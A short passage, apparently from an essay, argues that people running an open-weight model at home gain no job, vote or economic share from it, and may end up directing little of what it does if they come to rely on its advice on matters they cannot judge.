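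People who run an open-weight model at home could use it without permission or monitoring, but it would not give them a job, a vote that counted or a share in the companies that ran the economy. They might also come to follow its advice on matters they could no longer judge for themselves, in which case they would direct very little of what it did even though they owned it outright.
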